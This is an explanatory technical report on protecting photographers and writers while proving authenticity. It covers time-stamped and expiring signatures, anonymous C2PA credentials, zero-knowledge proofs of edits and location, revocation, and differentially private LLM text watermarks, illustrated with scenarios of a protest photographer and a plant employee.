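A service can also time-stamp files cheaply by combining the hashes of a million files into one and paying for a single time-stamp. Each file's owner then needs only 20 further hashes, or 640 bytes, to show that their file was included. Arun and colleagues say that deniable email depends on nobody routinely time-stamping signed messages in bulk, which is an assumption about people's habits. ZK Email's archive already time-stamps the keys it collects, and it temporarily stores hashes and signatures from contributed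 emails so that it can reconstruct old keys. If it time-stamped those records too, each of those emails would have lasting proof, even if the provider later published its key.

Green considers this a secondary problem for email, and he is probably right for most victims. A thief who breaks into a mailbox today can't go back and timestamp messages from 2019. But the argument is much weaker for a published photograph, because the police can get it on the same day as everyone else.

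The available defence is to let the recipient forge signatures from the start, as KeyForge+ and designated verifier signatures do. A time-stamp on such a message proves only that the sender or the recipient made it. Arun and colleagues note that designers can combine this approach with expiry, so that a proof convinces one chosen recipient for a limited time and never convinces anyone else. This could suit the plant employee's video of the valve, but not a picture meant for the public.

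### Content Credentials and the EU's Code

C2PA signing normally includes this time-stamp, so if an online phone put any of the expiring signatures above into an otherwise ordinary Content Credential, the time-stamp would turn that signature into permanent proof within seconds.

When a C2PA certificate expires, its private key stays secret and nobody gains the ability to forge signatures, so the expiry date can't replace an expiring signature.

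Leaving out the time-stamp would help only until someone else recorded the date. A manifest repository may log when it received a credential. A social media post is also dated, so if the platform keeps the file's signed metadata, the post shows that the signature existed by that date. Once California's ban on stripping that metadata takes effect in January 2027, posting a signed picture on a large platform could work as an informal time-stamp for anyone who trusts the platform's records.

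The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to sign and time-stamp the metadata of AI-generated files, so a company that left out the time-stamp to let its signature lapse would not comply. Letting the signer write the time into the signed record would allow the signature to expire, but it would defeat the purpose of the stamp, because once the key was public, a forger could write any time they liked. A stamp from an independent authority prevents this.

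Lasting proof is less of a drawback for users of AI tools than for photographers, since the Code's signature should name the company, not the user. European law lets phone makers offer expiring signatures for camera pictures, but the Code rules them out for AI images.

### The protest photograph with a 30-day expiry

Suppose a phone maker offers signatures that expire as proof. The phone signs each picture with a new key, adds no time-stamp, and publishes the private key 30 days later.

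The photographer is no safer than now during the first 30 days, when the police are most likely to be looking. The benefit comes later, mainly for unpublished pictures. If the police seize the journalist's laptop in July and find ten more frames from the same street, the signatures on those frames prove nothing unless someone stamped them in time. The signature on the published picture may still be proof, because the police could have stamped it on 15 May.

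If the phone reused one key, the match with the wedding picture would also remain after the signature expired. The photographer could say that anyone might have forged it after 13 June, but a name would be enough for the police to start asking questions.

Publishing the keys creates two problems. If the phone releases a month's keys together, anyone can see which pictures came from the same phone. The maker could mix the keys of thousands of phones before publishing them, but it would hold a record linking keys to phones, which the police could demand. The police could also seize the phone on 1 June and keep it switched off, so that it never publishes the key. A signature that anyone can forge after a slow computation avoids both problems, because the phone has nothing to publish.

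The newspaper, however, needs the signature to remain proof. In England a person generally has a year to sue for defamation, so the officer could wait for the signature to lapse and then sue over a picture the newspaper could no longer prove genuine. A careful newspaper would time-stamp the file when it arrived. This would protect the newspaper but leave permanent evidence about its source in its archive, and the photographer might never learn that the 30 days no longer applied.

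The editor could instead replace the phone's credential with the newspaper's own and time-stamp that. Readers could then confirm at any later date that the newspaper had the picture on 15 May. This would rule out a forgery made afterwards, whether with better AI or to fit the evidence at the trial.

The injured man may lose the most. He probably doesn't know that signatures can be time-stamped, and 13 June may have passed by the time he finds a lawyer. The police and the newspaper can plan for an expiry date, but he depends on someone else having done so.

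A historian who finds the file on an old disk in 2056 will see a signature that matches the signing key but proves nothing, because that key has been public for 30 years. Forged pictures with equally good signatures may be in circulation, and a poorly designed checking tool might mark them all as valid. The historian would have to compare the picture with other records of the protest, as historians do now with unsigned photographs. If the newspaper's stamped copy survives, it can show that the picture existed by the stamped date, provided that archivists renewed the stamp before its certificate expired or its cryptography became insecure.

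A longer expiry would help the newspaper and the man, but it would also give the police more time to find a copy and timestamp it. No expiry date avoids this, because the photograph is public from the first day. Expiry works better for private material, because the people who might want to timestamp it don't yet have it.

### Whether anyone has built one

Nobody appears to have released a media credential whose signature stops being proof after a set time. Specter, Park and Green built KeyForge and TimeForge as prototypes for Postfix, a widely used mail server. Beck and colleagues wrote their signatures in Python and described a use in email. Arun and colleagues discuss messaging, email and voting. In their voting example, a machine could give each voter a proof, valid for only 60 seconds, of how it recorded their vote, so that nobody could use the proof to sell or coerce the vote.

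Even the largest of these signatures is small compared with a modern picture file, so size would not prevent a version for photographs. Lack of demand is a bigger obstacle. Camera makers sell Content Credentials to people who want their pictures believed years later, and customers who don't want their pictures to be traceable can already switch signing off. An expiring credential would be for people who need an editor to believe a picture this month but don't want anyone to be able to prove where it came from next year. They would also have to trust everyone who received the picture not to preserve the proof with a time-stamp, which takes only a few seconds.

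## Authenticating a file without naming its signer

A time-stamp preserves whatever a signature proved when it was made, so it can expose the photographer only if the signature could already be traced to them. Anonymous credentials avoid that risk because they identify the signer only as a member of a group, such as all phones of one model or all members of a press agency. The proof is still permanent, and anyone can check it.

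An anonymous credential protects the photographer only while nothing connects them to the file. If the police find the signed original on the photographer's phone, the signature becomes strong evidence against them. A deniable record would add nothing to the case, because somebody else could have produced it. This holds even if a detective has already concluded from security footage that the photographer took the protest picture. But with an anonymous credential, the officer can never claim that anyone could have forged the signature, even 20 years later.

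An anonymous credential is enough when people need to know only what kind of source made a file, as readers of the protest picture do. But as with a ring signature, other records can narrow the group of possible signers. If a press agency's assignment sheet shows that it sent two photographers to the protest, a credential proving that the signer belongs to the agency leaves only those two as candidates.

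### Four ways to hide the signer

Christian Paquin, in *Privacy for C2PA signers* (March 2026), compares four ways to protect the person who signs a file. One of his examples is a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show which agency they belong to. The agency would rather not be able to identify the photographer, in case someone forces it to. Another example is an artist like Banksy who wants people to recognise their work without learning their real name.

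| Method | Can the public link two pictures? | Can the issuer recognise a signer's certificate? | Does C2PA support it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes | Nobody else vouches for the signer |
| New certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes | The issuer must supply a certificate for every picture |
| BBS credential | No | No | No | The standard and the checking tools need a new signature method |
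| Zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly | Somebody must process the file after signing, and checking tools must learn to read the result |

The first method suits the artist, who can make their own certificate and publish it on their website for comparison. It proves only that the same key signed all the pictures. Because the certificate doesn't come from a listed issuer, a checking tool can find the signature valid but not trusted. A forger could make a certificate just as easily. The protest photographer could use this method to build a reputation under a pseudonym, but each picture would add clues about where they live and travel, and one mistake that revealed their name would link it to all the pictures.

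### One certificate per picture

Google chose the second method for its Pixel 10 phones. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the phone uses each key and certificate for only one picture, to prevent the kind of match that linked the protest picture to the wedding picture.

Google also issues the certificates, so it must keep forgers from getting them. It relies on attestation, a signed report from the phone's hardware, rather than on user accounts, which would leave a record of who received which certificate. The report shows that the phone is genuine, that it started with approved software, and how recent its security updates are. It also shows that the request came from a registered app and that the private key was created inside the security chip, but not who owns the phone. Google says its issuing service does not log information,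 such as network addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user.

Lynch and Hanna conclude that neither Google nor anyone else could use the credentials to link a user's pictures. Paquin, however, finds that one-use certificates do not stop an issuer from recognising and tracing each one. Both can be right, because an issuer sees every public key it certifies and could keep a list, but Google says it chooses not to keep the details that would make one useful. Users have to trust that policy, and a court might order Google to start logging, as happened to Proton. A photographer whose phone backs up pictures to Google has a more immediate problem, because their account contains the protest picture itself.

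The Pixel 10 can also time-stamp pictures without a connection. It keeps a trusted clock in a secure part of the phone that the user cannot alter, and signs its own time-stamps. The phone sends no hash to an outside time-stamping authority, so the police cannot ask one which network address sent it. But a photographer who wants the proof to lapse can no longer achieve that by keeping the phone offline. The clock runs only while the phone is on, so a protester who switches the phone off on the way would probably need a connection before it could time-stamp pictures again.

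Time-stamps also need a signing key. If a phone used the same one for several pictures, the time-stamps could be used to link those pictures, even if their certificates could not. Lynch and Hanna say that no two pictures share a public key, but this rules out reuse only if it applies to time-stamping keys too.

If every picture gets its own certificate, a company whose 10 million phones each take five pictures a day has to issue 50 million certificates a day. Paquin's earlier draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, describes this method as hard to deploy because it complicates key management. The Pixel 10 shows that it is feasible for a company that controls the phone, its software and the issuer.

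Some camera makers design their provenance systems for known customers. Nikon owners import a certificate from their online account, and the cameras can record the photographer, the time and the camera used. In May 2026 Canon began offering news organisations a system that issues certificates, applies time-stamps and manages provenance records (Canon, 2026). A newsroom may want all of this, but a photographer who borrows its camera for a sensitive story should assume that the records could be used to identify them.

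### A signature that looks different every time

BBS (Boneh-Boyen-Shacham) signatures can hide the signer from the issuer as well. An IETF draft describes how an issuer signs several attributes, such as a photographer's name, agency and role, with one constant-size signature. The photographer can later prove that they have a valid signature while revealing only their agency. The proof hides the signature, so the signature can't serve as a serial number.

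In simplified form, the agency has a private number x and publishes a matching public key. It combines the attributes m₁ to mₙ into one point on an elliptic curve,

B = P + m₁·H₁ + … + mₙ·Hₙ,

where P and H₁ to Hₙ are fixed public points. It then picks a random number e and finds the point A for which

(x + e)·A = B.

A and e are the signature. For each picture, the phone picks a new random number r and computes

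A′ = r·A and B′ = r·(B − e·A).

The equation for A means that B − e·A equals x·A, so B′ = x·A′. A verifier can check the second equation with the agency's public key without knowing x. The phone also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it made both points from a credential containing the revealed attributes, and ties that proof to the picture's hash.

The next picture gets a new r and therefore a different A′. Even the agency can't tell which of its credentials produced a given A′, because for every credential it has issued, some value of r would give the same A′. Paquin's agency wants this. If a court demands the photographer's name, the agency can't work it out from A′, though its assignment sheet could still identify the photographer.

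Paquin has built a prototype that ties a BBS credential to a C2PA file, but the C2PA standard accepts only X.509 certificates for the camera software's signature. A photographer could put a BBS credential in the optional identity assertion, but Paquin warned in an earlier draft that the X.509 signature beside it could undo the credential's privacy. If the phone uses each X.509 certificate only once, the combination could hide the photographer from the public, but not from the certificate issuer.

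BBS can also reveal more than the attributes a signer chooses to disclose. According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-04-29* (2025), a meeting record from the web standards body, a BBS proof reveals the positions of the disclosed attributes, so issuers would need a common layout. If an agency listed members' roles third until 2024 and fourth afterwards, a proof disclosing a photographer's role would show roughly when they joined.

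### Removing the certificate after signing

The fourth method needs no new cameras or issuers. The phone signs the picture with an ordinary certificate, and before publication somebody replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof of three facts:

1. The picture has not changed.
2. The certificate was valid when the replacement took place.
3. A trusted issuer supplied the certificate.

The proof hides the certificate's serial number, public key and dates. It can also hide the issuer's name by showing only that the issuer belongs to a trusted group. A journalist who receives a signed video from a confidential source could replace the signature with the proof, so the source would need no special software.

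Paquin's second prototype replaces the ECDSA signatures that C2PA already uses with anonymous ones. The original signing follows the standard, but current checking tools can't process the anonymous signature, so the newspaper's readers couldn't check it until tool makers added support. The replacement hides only the signer, so the journalist still has to redact the location and any revealing thumbnail.

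The weak point is the original file. If the police find it on the journalist's laptop, they have the phone's certificate and an undeniable signature. BBS protects the photographer better if the phone has deleted r, because then even someone with the photographer's credential can't test which proofs came from it. One-use certificates protect against a search of the phone's keys only if the phone deletes each key and certificate after use. With any of these methods, the police could still find the picture in the phone's gallery.

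The pixels may also identify the camera. Tiny differences between sensors leave a faint pattern of noise in every picture a camera takes. Forensic examiners can estimate this pattern from a few dozen photographs and look for it in others. For this reason, a participant in *Google Pixel 10 C2PA support to verify AI generated media authenticity*, a thread on the forum of the privacy-focused phone system GrapheneOS, doubted that any two pictures from one camera are truly unlinkable. Heavy processing in modern phones makes the method less reliable, but the police could try it using the wedding pictures on the photographer's website, whatever the credentials contained.

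### Proving an edit without showing the original

When a newspaper crops a picture, readers have to trust the editing software that signs the new version. A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for this trust. If x is the published picture, f the edit, w the original, σ the camera's signature and vk the camera's public key, the newspaper proves that it knows a w and σ for which

x = f(w) and σ is a valid signature on w under vk.

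Readers learn that the newspaper made only the stated edit, but they learn nothing about the parts it removed. The photographer's reflection in the shop window would stay hidden, whereas a thumbnail of the original might reveal it.

Naveh and Tromer, in *PhotoProof* (2016), showed that this could work for any set of permitted edits. Each editor could add a new proof without seeing the original, and the final proof would cover the whole history without revealing which edits it contained. But the prototype handled only small images. According to *ZK-IMG* (2022), which describes a later system, PhotoProof took 306 seconds to prove an edit to an image of 128 by 128 pixels.

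The main difficulty is the hash. A 30-megapixel photograph contains about 90 megabytes of data, and the proof has to show that all of it hashes to the value the camera signed. SHA-256 scrambles bits in ways that take a great deal of computation to prove. *VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, uses a different hash, h = M·v, where v is the list of pixel values and M is a fixed public table of random numbers. It needs only multiplication and addition, which take little computation to prove. Cameras would have to adopt this hash, so the method wouldn't work for pictures that today's cameras have already signed.

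VerITAS took 24 minutes to prove the hash of a 30-megapixel picture on a machine with 131 gigabytes of memory, at an estimated cost of $0.99, but readers would need over three minutes to check the proof. A second version took an hour and cost $2.42, but cut the check to a fifth of a second. Each edit needs another proof of 100 to 200 kilobytes, which took 1.4 to 5.8 minutes to make after a setup of 2 to 11 minutes. Newsrooms could do this for important pictures, though perhaps not for every picture on a busy day.

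Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, wanted the proofs to run on an ordinary laptop. On one with 36 gigabytes of memory, VerITAS failed on pictures larger than about four megapixels. Greiner and colleagues compared their own system with two other designs on a 33-megapixel picture cropped to half its size:

| Design | Time to make the proof | Memory | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
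| HyperVerITAS | Under 7 minutes | 27 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| Many small steps folded into one proof | 1 hour 52 minutes | 9.4 GB | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |
| Separate proofs for tiles of the picture | 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 5 minutes | 129 KB |

The fastest design produces a proof more than three times the size of the uncompressed original, which is too large for a newspaper to expect its readers to download. The folded proof is the most practical for readers, and a newspaper could use it for the protest picture if it could wait two hours.

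A carelessly designed proof can leak information. VerITAS converts a colour picture to grey by rounding a weighted sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, and it publishes the rounding remainders so that readers can check the arithmetic. On average, about 66,000 colours produce each shade of grey, but knowing the remainder narrows them to about 660. Greiner and colleagues warn that somebody could use the remainders to reconstruct a close copy of the original. If a newspaper removed the colour to disguise a witness's jacket, readers might therefore be able to recover it. HyperVerITAS keeps the remainders secret and proves only that they are small.

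These systems hide the original but not necessarily its signer. In VerITAS the reader receives the camera's public key, and if the camera reuses that key, the police could use it to find the wedding picture. Datta and colleagues suggest moving the key into the secret part of the proof. The proof would also have to show that a trusted issuer certified the hidden key, because anyone can create a key and sign a fake with it. This would combine an edit proof with Paquin's fourth method.

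### Proving roughly where a picture was taken

*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, from August 2026, applies the same kind of proof to a single field of the manifest. The photographer could use it to show that the protest picture was taken in the capital without revealing the street corner. The software reads the signed coordinates, proves that they lie within a chosen distance of a public point, deletes them and attaches the proof in an update manifest. The 768-byte proof took 0.64 seconds to make on a laptop and 222 milliseconds to check. The method approximates the distance, but 99 per cent of errors were below 36 metres at city scale and below about 1.1 kilometres at country scale.

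The proof covers a circle, which is a poor match for a national border. Chile is more than 4,000 kilometres long but less than 200 kilometres wide on average. Any circle wholly inside it is small, so proving that a picture comes from Chile would also reveal which region it came from.

Repeated questions can also reveal where a photo was taken. If a service will prove, or refuse to prove, that the photo was taken within any circle an investigator names, the investigator can choose each circle to halve the remaining area. In a city ten kilometres across, 27 answers are enough to narrow the location to one square metre. The photographer should therefore attach one fixed proof to the file and answer no further questions.

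The formal definition has a more basic gap. The editor proves something about coordinates they have committed to, but the definition doesn't require these to be the coordinates used to compute the hash that the phone signed. A dishonest editor could commit to a point in another city and correctly prove that it lies there. The proof could close this gap by recomputing the signed hash, but SHA-256 takes tens of thousands of equations and the published calculation has only 334, so a secure version would probably take longer than 0.64 seconds.

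The same technique can hide the fingerprint that lookup tools use to match a picture with its stored manifest, so outsiders could no longer link two manifests by comparing their fingerprints. But the repository, or whoever else makes the proofs, must still know the fingerprint, so the technique does not protect the photographer from an order served on that custodian.

### Revoking a key when nobody knows whose it is

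Anonymous credentials also protect forgers. Nikon's response to the flaw in its Z6III camera shows how revocation works when the issuer knows its customers. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, later made his camera sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), when Nikon revoked the Z6III's certificates, it emailed registered users to say that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof. Cameras that didn't reconnect to Nikon's service could keep signing pictures. The available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so Horshack's pictures failed the check only when someone turned that setting on.

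Google's issuing service could not send such an email, because it can't match its certificates to users. If Google ever revoked a batch that included the protest picture's certificate, the photographer might learn of it only when a checking tool rejected the picture at the officer's trial.

One-use certificates also make misuse hard to contain. If somebody takes full control of a phone, as Buchanan did, and signs a thousand fabricated pictures, each picture carries an unrelated certificate. Google could revoke the certificate of each fake that somebody reported, but could not use it to find the others. It could refuse new certificates to phones with vulnerable software, since attestation shows how recent their updates are. But to invalidate the unreported fakes already in circulation, it would have to revoke whole batches of certificates, including many on genuine pictures.

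C2PA limits the damage by allowing revocation to apply only to signatures time-stamped in certain periods, so pictures from before the first known misuse could stay valid. But an attacker may have used the flaw long before anyone noticed, and a phone that time-stamps its own pictures must also stop the attacker from backdating them.

Zero-knowledge proofs over certificates make revocation harder to check, because readers can't look up a hidden serial number on a list of revoked certificates. The proof could also show that the certificate was not on the list the day the proof was made. But if the issuer revokes the certificate a month later, the old proof still passes, and only someone with the original file can make a new one. A newspaper that wants to keep its evidence current therefore has a reason to store the file that identifies its source.

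With BBS, an issuer can include a hidden number in each credential and publish the numbers it has revoked. Every new proof must then show that the credential's hidden number is not on the list. This works if someone finds a stolen credential and can read its number. If the only evidence of misuse is a fake picture, nobody knows which number to revoke. The issuer could keep a master key that reveals the signer of any proof, but the police could demand that it use the key on the protest picture.

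A less drastic answer is to let a platform recognise a returning user without learning who they are. Kalos and Bernstein (2025), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, propose an extension for this purpose. In the usual construction, the credential contains a secret number s, and each proof shows the platform a pseudonym

N = s·H(platform),

where H turns the platform's name into a point on the curve. The same person always has the same N on one platform, so the platform can block a forger, but two platforms can't compare their users.

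But if the photographer posted both pictures on one platform, the pseudonym would again connect the protest picture to the wedding picture. The platform could reduce this risk by adding the current month to its name in the formula. The wedding picture from March and the protest picture from May would then have different pseudonyms, but a forger the platform blocked in May could return in June.

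## Watermarks that measure AI use without exposing individual texts

Hiding the signer does little for the plant employee, who put no credential on the safety statement. The employee worries that a detector will find an AI watermark in the text and give the managers an excuse to dismiss it. But some people who want watermarks aren't interested in any particular text. A regulator may only want to know what share of the complaints it receives come from AI. A design from November 2026 makes it possible to measure such shares while leaving each text deniable.

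### A survey in which any answer may be false

The design borrows from randomised response, a survey method Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, in which chance decides whether each person tells the truth. Suppose a union wants to know how many of a plant's 200 workers have signed inspection sheets without doing the inspection. Few would admit it, because the managers might see the answers. With randomised response, each worker secretly draws one of four cards. Three are marked "answer truthfully" and one is marked "give the opposite answer".

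A worker who has skipped an inspection therefore says yes with probability π₁ = 0.75, and a worker who hasn't says yes with probability π₀ = 0.25. If H is the share of workers who say yes, the union can estimate the true share λ with

λ̂ = (H − π₀) / (π₁ − π₀).

If 70 of the 200 say yes, H is 0.35 and the estimate is (0.35 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2, or 40 workers. About 30 of the 70 will have skipped an inspection, and the other 40 will have drawn the card with the instruction to lie. Anyone who said yes can therefore credibly claim to have drawn that card. This protection makes the union's estimate less accurate. With 200 workers, it will typically be wrong by about six percentage points.

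### What epsilon limits

Local differential privacy turns this protection into a number, ε (epsilon). A survey has it if, for every possible answer,

Pr[answer | did it] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer | didn't do it],

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. No answer can then multiply the odds that a person did it, or didn't, by more than e^ε. With the cards, the largest ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy and a less accurate estimate. The word "local" means that the randomness enters before anybody collects the answer, so no custodian ever holds the truth.

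The condition has to hold for every answer. In a common variant of the survey, people toss a coin, tell the truth on heads and say "yes" on tails. Someone who says "yes" can still deny guilt, but only an innocent person can say "no", so that answer proves innocence and no value of ε satisfies the condition.

Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, apply the same idea to text. Let p(y) be the probability that a model without a watermark writes the text y, and q(y | k) the probability that the watermarked model writes it when the secret key is k. They require, for every key and every text,

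e^(−ε) × p(y) ≤ q(y | k) ≤ e^ε × p(y).

Because the rule applies to each key separately, it limits what the provider, the police or a thief can learn from a text even when they have the key.

The definition compares a model with and without its watermark, so meeting it does not disguise writing that sounds like AI. Anthropic points out that detection software such as Pangram works without a key by looking for habits of phrasing. The plant's managers could still run the employee's statement through such a program.

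### One hidden bit for the whole text

Most text watermarks leave a little evidence in every word, which adds up quickly. Han and Hashimoto's Red-Green Sequence watermark hides a single bit in the entire answer. The colours are only labels, and readers see ordinary text. The software works as follows:

1. The model writes a draft in the usual way.
2. A hash function combines the draft with the secret key and returns a number between 0 and 2¹²⁸. If the number falls in the lower half of that range, the draft is green. Otherwise it is red.
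3. The software returns every green draft to the user.
4. It returns a red draft with probability e^(−ε). Otherwise it discards the draft and the model writes another.

In the tests the software stopped after 20 drafts and returned the last one, whatever its colour.

Suppose ε is 1, so that the software keeps a red draft about 37 per cent of the time. Of every 1,000 drafts, about 500 are green, and the software returns them all. It also returns about 184 of the 500 red ones. Users therefore receive about 684 texts, of which 500, or 73 per cent, are green. Text from any other source, including people, is green about 50 per cent of the time, because the hash assigns colours as if by tossing a coin.

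By the same figures, a provider would generate an average of 1,000 / 684, or about 1.5, drafts per answer. Han and Hashimoto measured slightly fewer than 1.5 on real prompts when ε was 1, and about two when ε was 2 or 3. Most watermarks need no extra drafts, so this is a large increase in computation for a company that answers millions of questions a day. But Han and Hashimoto coloured only the first 50 or 100 tokens of each text. A provider that did the same could settle the colour at the start of an answer and then let the model finish it, so the discarded drafts would be short.

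They also tested a version that generates a fixed number of drafts, such as 20, and chooses one using adjusted probabilities. With ε at 1, this version can make up to 82 per cent of marked texts green, which improves the estimates, but the model has to write all the drafts for each text.

### What a green result proves

Suppose the managers think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI wrote the employee's statement, and they learn that the statement is green. The result multiplies the odds by 0.73 / 0.50, or about 1.46:

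0.20 / 0.80 × 1.46 = 0.365, which is a probability of about 27 per cent.

A red result would lower the probability to about 12 per cent. By comparison, a positive result from the simple SynthID-Text detector that caught 57 per cent of marked texts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate would raise a 20 per cent probability to 93 per cent.

The table shows how the figures change with ε, assuming that half of all texts are green and the model's answers vary widely. The last column also assumes that a fifth of the texts are AI-written.

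| ε | Marked texts that are green | 20% suspicion after a green result | 20% suspicion after a red result | Typical error when estimating AI use from 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 24% | 16% | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 12% | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 88% | 31% | 6% | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 95% | 32% | 2% | 1.0 points |

However large ε is, one green result can at most double the odds that a text is AI-generated, because half of all human writing is also green. A larger ε mostly makes red results more informative. At ε = 3, a red result nearly clears the writer of using AI, but this helps only the half of honest writers who get one.

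The limit also makes it harder for a provider to identify who wrote a text by secretly giving each customer a different key. Han and Hashimoto prove that seeing one text can multiply the probability of any key by at most e^(2ε), or about 7.4 when ε is 1. If the provider suspected all 200 workers equally, one text could raise the probability that a given worker wrote it from 0.5 per cent to at most 3.7 per cent. With the Red-Green Sequence watermark, the probability would rise to only about 0.7 per cent.

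A provider could publish the key. Anyone could then ask the model 1,000 questions and check that about 73 per cent of the answers were green, a test that users of today's watermarks cannot run. The test would not rule out a second, hidden watermark. Publishing the key would also make tampering easier, because a user could reword an AI text until it turned red, and a campaigner could post thousands of green human texts to make AI use look more common.

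### Invisible to readers but clear to whoever has the key

Older distortion-free watermarks, such as Claude's version of SynthID-Text, do not offer the same protection to individual texts, despite their name. They leave the model's word probabilities unchanged only on average over all possible keys, so anyone who has the key in use can still detect the pattern.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a distortion-free watermark. Its detector finds 91 to 95 per cent of marked 256-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. One positive result would raise the managers' suspicion from 20 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

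An undetectable watermark meets a stricter cryptographic standard, under which nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked text from unmarked text. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with achieving this by improving a scheme he devised at OpenAI in 2022. Han and Hashimoto observe that, for a known key, the gap between marked and unmarked text both makes strong detection possible and destroys privacy. The watermark is therefore undetectable only to people without the key. An employee who took "undetectable" at face value would have no protection from a court order served on the provider.

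### Estimating AI use from 10,000 texts

Evidence that is nearly worthless for one statement becomes useful in bulk. Suppose a regulator collects 10,000 complaints, of which AI wrote 2,000. With ε at 1, the expected number of green texts is

2,000 × 0.731 + 8,000 × 0.5 = 5,462.

The regulator knows only that 54.62 per cent are green, and applies the union's formula:

(0.5462 − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5) = 0.20.

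Chance will usually move the estimate by about two percentage points, so the regulator could report a share of between roughly 16 and 24 per cent. That range is narrow enough to tell a fifth from a half, but too wide to detect a rise from 20 to 21 per cent. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so halving it takes 40,000 complaints.

Han and Hashimoto tested the method on four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In mixtures of 2,000 passages of web text with ε at 1, the mean squared error was 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4.4 percentage points. The estimates had little systematic bias, averaging only 0.4 points too high or too low. In a harder test, where all 100 essays in a batch answered the same question and ε was 2, the mean squared error was 0.0113, or a typical error of about 11 points. With that accuracy,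 a teacher could learn whether AI wrote few or most of a year group's essays, but little more.

Computer code gave worse results, especially when few of the samples were marked. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, drawing another draft doesn't change the colour, so fewer marked texts are green than the formula predicts and the estimate is usually too low. Han and Hashimoto found that colouring more texts green than would otherwise be best reduces this bias in large collections but increases random error.

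Repeated text can cause a larger error. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 complaints are copies of one letter that a campaign group wrote without AI. All the copies have the same colour, so if it is green, the regulator counts 250 more green texts than expected, and the estimate rises by about 11 points. Counting each distinct letter once avoids this error.

Editing is the most serious weakness. The hash covers the exact wording, so changing one word in the coloured passage gives the text a new random colour, and it then counts as human-written in the estimate. If half of the people who use AI edit the output, an actual share of 20 per cent will be estimated at 10 per cent. Adding a sentence at the beginning has the same effect when the hash covers only the opening tokens. Han and Hashimoto suggest hashes that tolerate small changes, but have not yet built a version that uses them.

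One argument for weaker watermarks is that strong ones lead users who fear detection to paraphrase their texts, which removes the mark. People would have less reason to do this if the mark revealed almost nothing about them. This is plausible, but the experiments involved no users, and many people edit AI drafts to improve them, which can also remove the mark. Until the hash tolerates edits, the estimate of AI use is best read as the share of text that people copied unchanged.

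### When one person publishes many texts

The protection applies to each text separately, so it weakens as a person's texts accumulate. Suppose a safety officer at the plant publishes 30 short reports under their own name, all copied unchanged from the AI tool. With ε at 1, about 21.9 of them will be green on average. Each green report multiplies the odds by 1.462 and each red one by 0.538, so the typical combined result is

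1.462^21.9 × 0.538^8.1 ≈ 28.

A reader who started with even odds that the officer uses AI would now put the odds at 28 to 1. A reader who started at 20 per cent would now be about 88 per cent sure.

The result varies a good deal between authors. About one such officer in six would have 19 or fewer green reports, for odds of 1.5 to 1 or less, and about one in seven would have 25 or more, for odds of at least 600 to 1. About eight in every 1,000 authors who never use AI would have 22 or more green texts out of 30 by chance.

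The anonymous statement is safer than the officer's reports because nobody can group it with the employee's other writing. But if the employee also files reports by name, the colours of those reports could show regular use of the tool, which might make managers more likely to suspect the employee of writing the statement. A long document can have the same problem. If the employee built it from 30 separate answers and left each one intact, a person who could tell where each answer began and ended would have 30 colours to check.

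A smaller ε would protect frequent users but make the estimates much less accurate. To keep the total ε across one user's 30 texts at 1, the provider would have to set it at 1/30 per text. The typical error from 10,000 texts would then be about 60 percentage points, and the regulator would need about eight million texts to bring it back to two.

Surveys can avoid the problem by having each person draw a card once and give the same answer every time, but Han and Hashimoto explain why this fails for a watermark. The software could always favour one colour for each user, but people who write without AI would still produce half green and half red texts, so an author whose texts were nearly all one colour would stand out. Han and Hashimoto offer no guarantee for a person who uses the model without limit, and a provider that adopted their watermark would have to tell frequent users so.

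### Which uses survive

A weak watermark is still useful for studying large collections of text. Han and Hashimoto cite earlier research that estimated AI use in conference peer reviews and biomedical papers, and a private watermark could support such work without giving anyone grounds to accuse a particular reviewer. A company assembling training data could also estimate how much of the data came from its own model, although it could not filter out individual documents.

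The watermark gives almost no evidence about any single document. If the regulator in the example above rejected every green complaint, it would reject 5,462 complaints, 4,000 of them written by people, and still accept 538 written by AI. A teacher could not use the watermark to show that one pupil had used AI, and an AI company could not use it to show that its model had not written a poison recipe. The company might still keep a log of the text it generates, and the employee's deniability would then depend on that log, however weak the watermark.

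Statistics can also harm members of a group without exposing any of them. If the regulator announced that AI had written 90 per cent of the complaints about chemical plants, the employee's managers could use the figure to cast doubt on the employee's statement without testing the statement itself. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the figure would be almost the same if the employee had never written anything.

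### Whether such a mark could meet the European duty

A watermark that leaves 27 per cent of marked texts looking slightly more human than average probably does not meet the Article 50 duty to make AI outputs detectable. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, the detector must let people "verify whether content has been generated or manipulated by their AI system", and a green result can't verify this for any text.

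According to Freshfields, the Act requires a marking method to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The private watermark would struggle with effectiveness and reliability by design, and with robustness because one edit erases it. It might do well on interoperability, since a provider could publish the key and let anyone build a detector. The Code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for interoperability. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, but a provider could hardly argue that stronger text marks are infeasible while Anthropic and Mistral have them.

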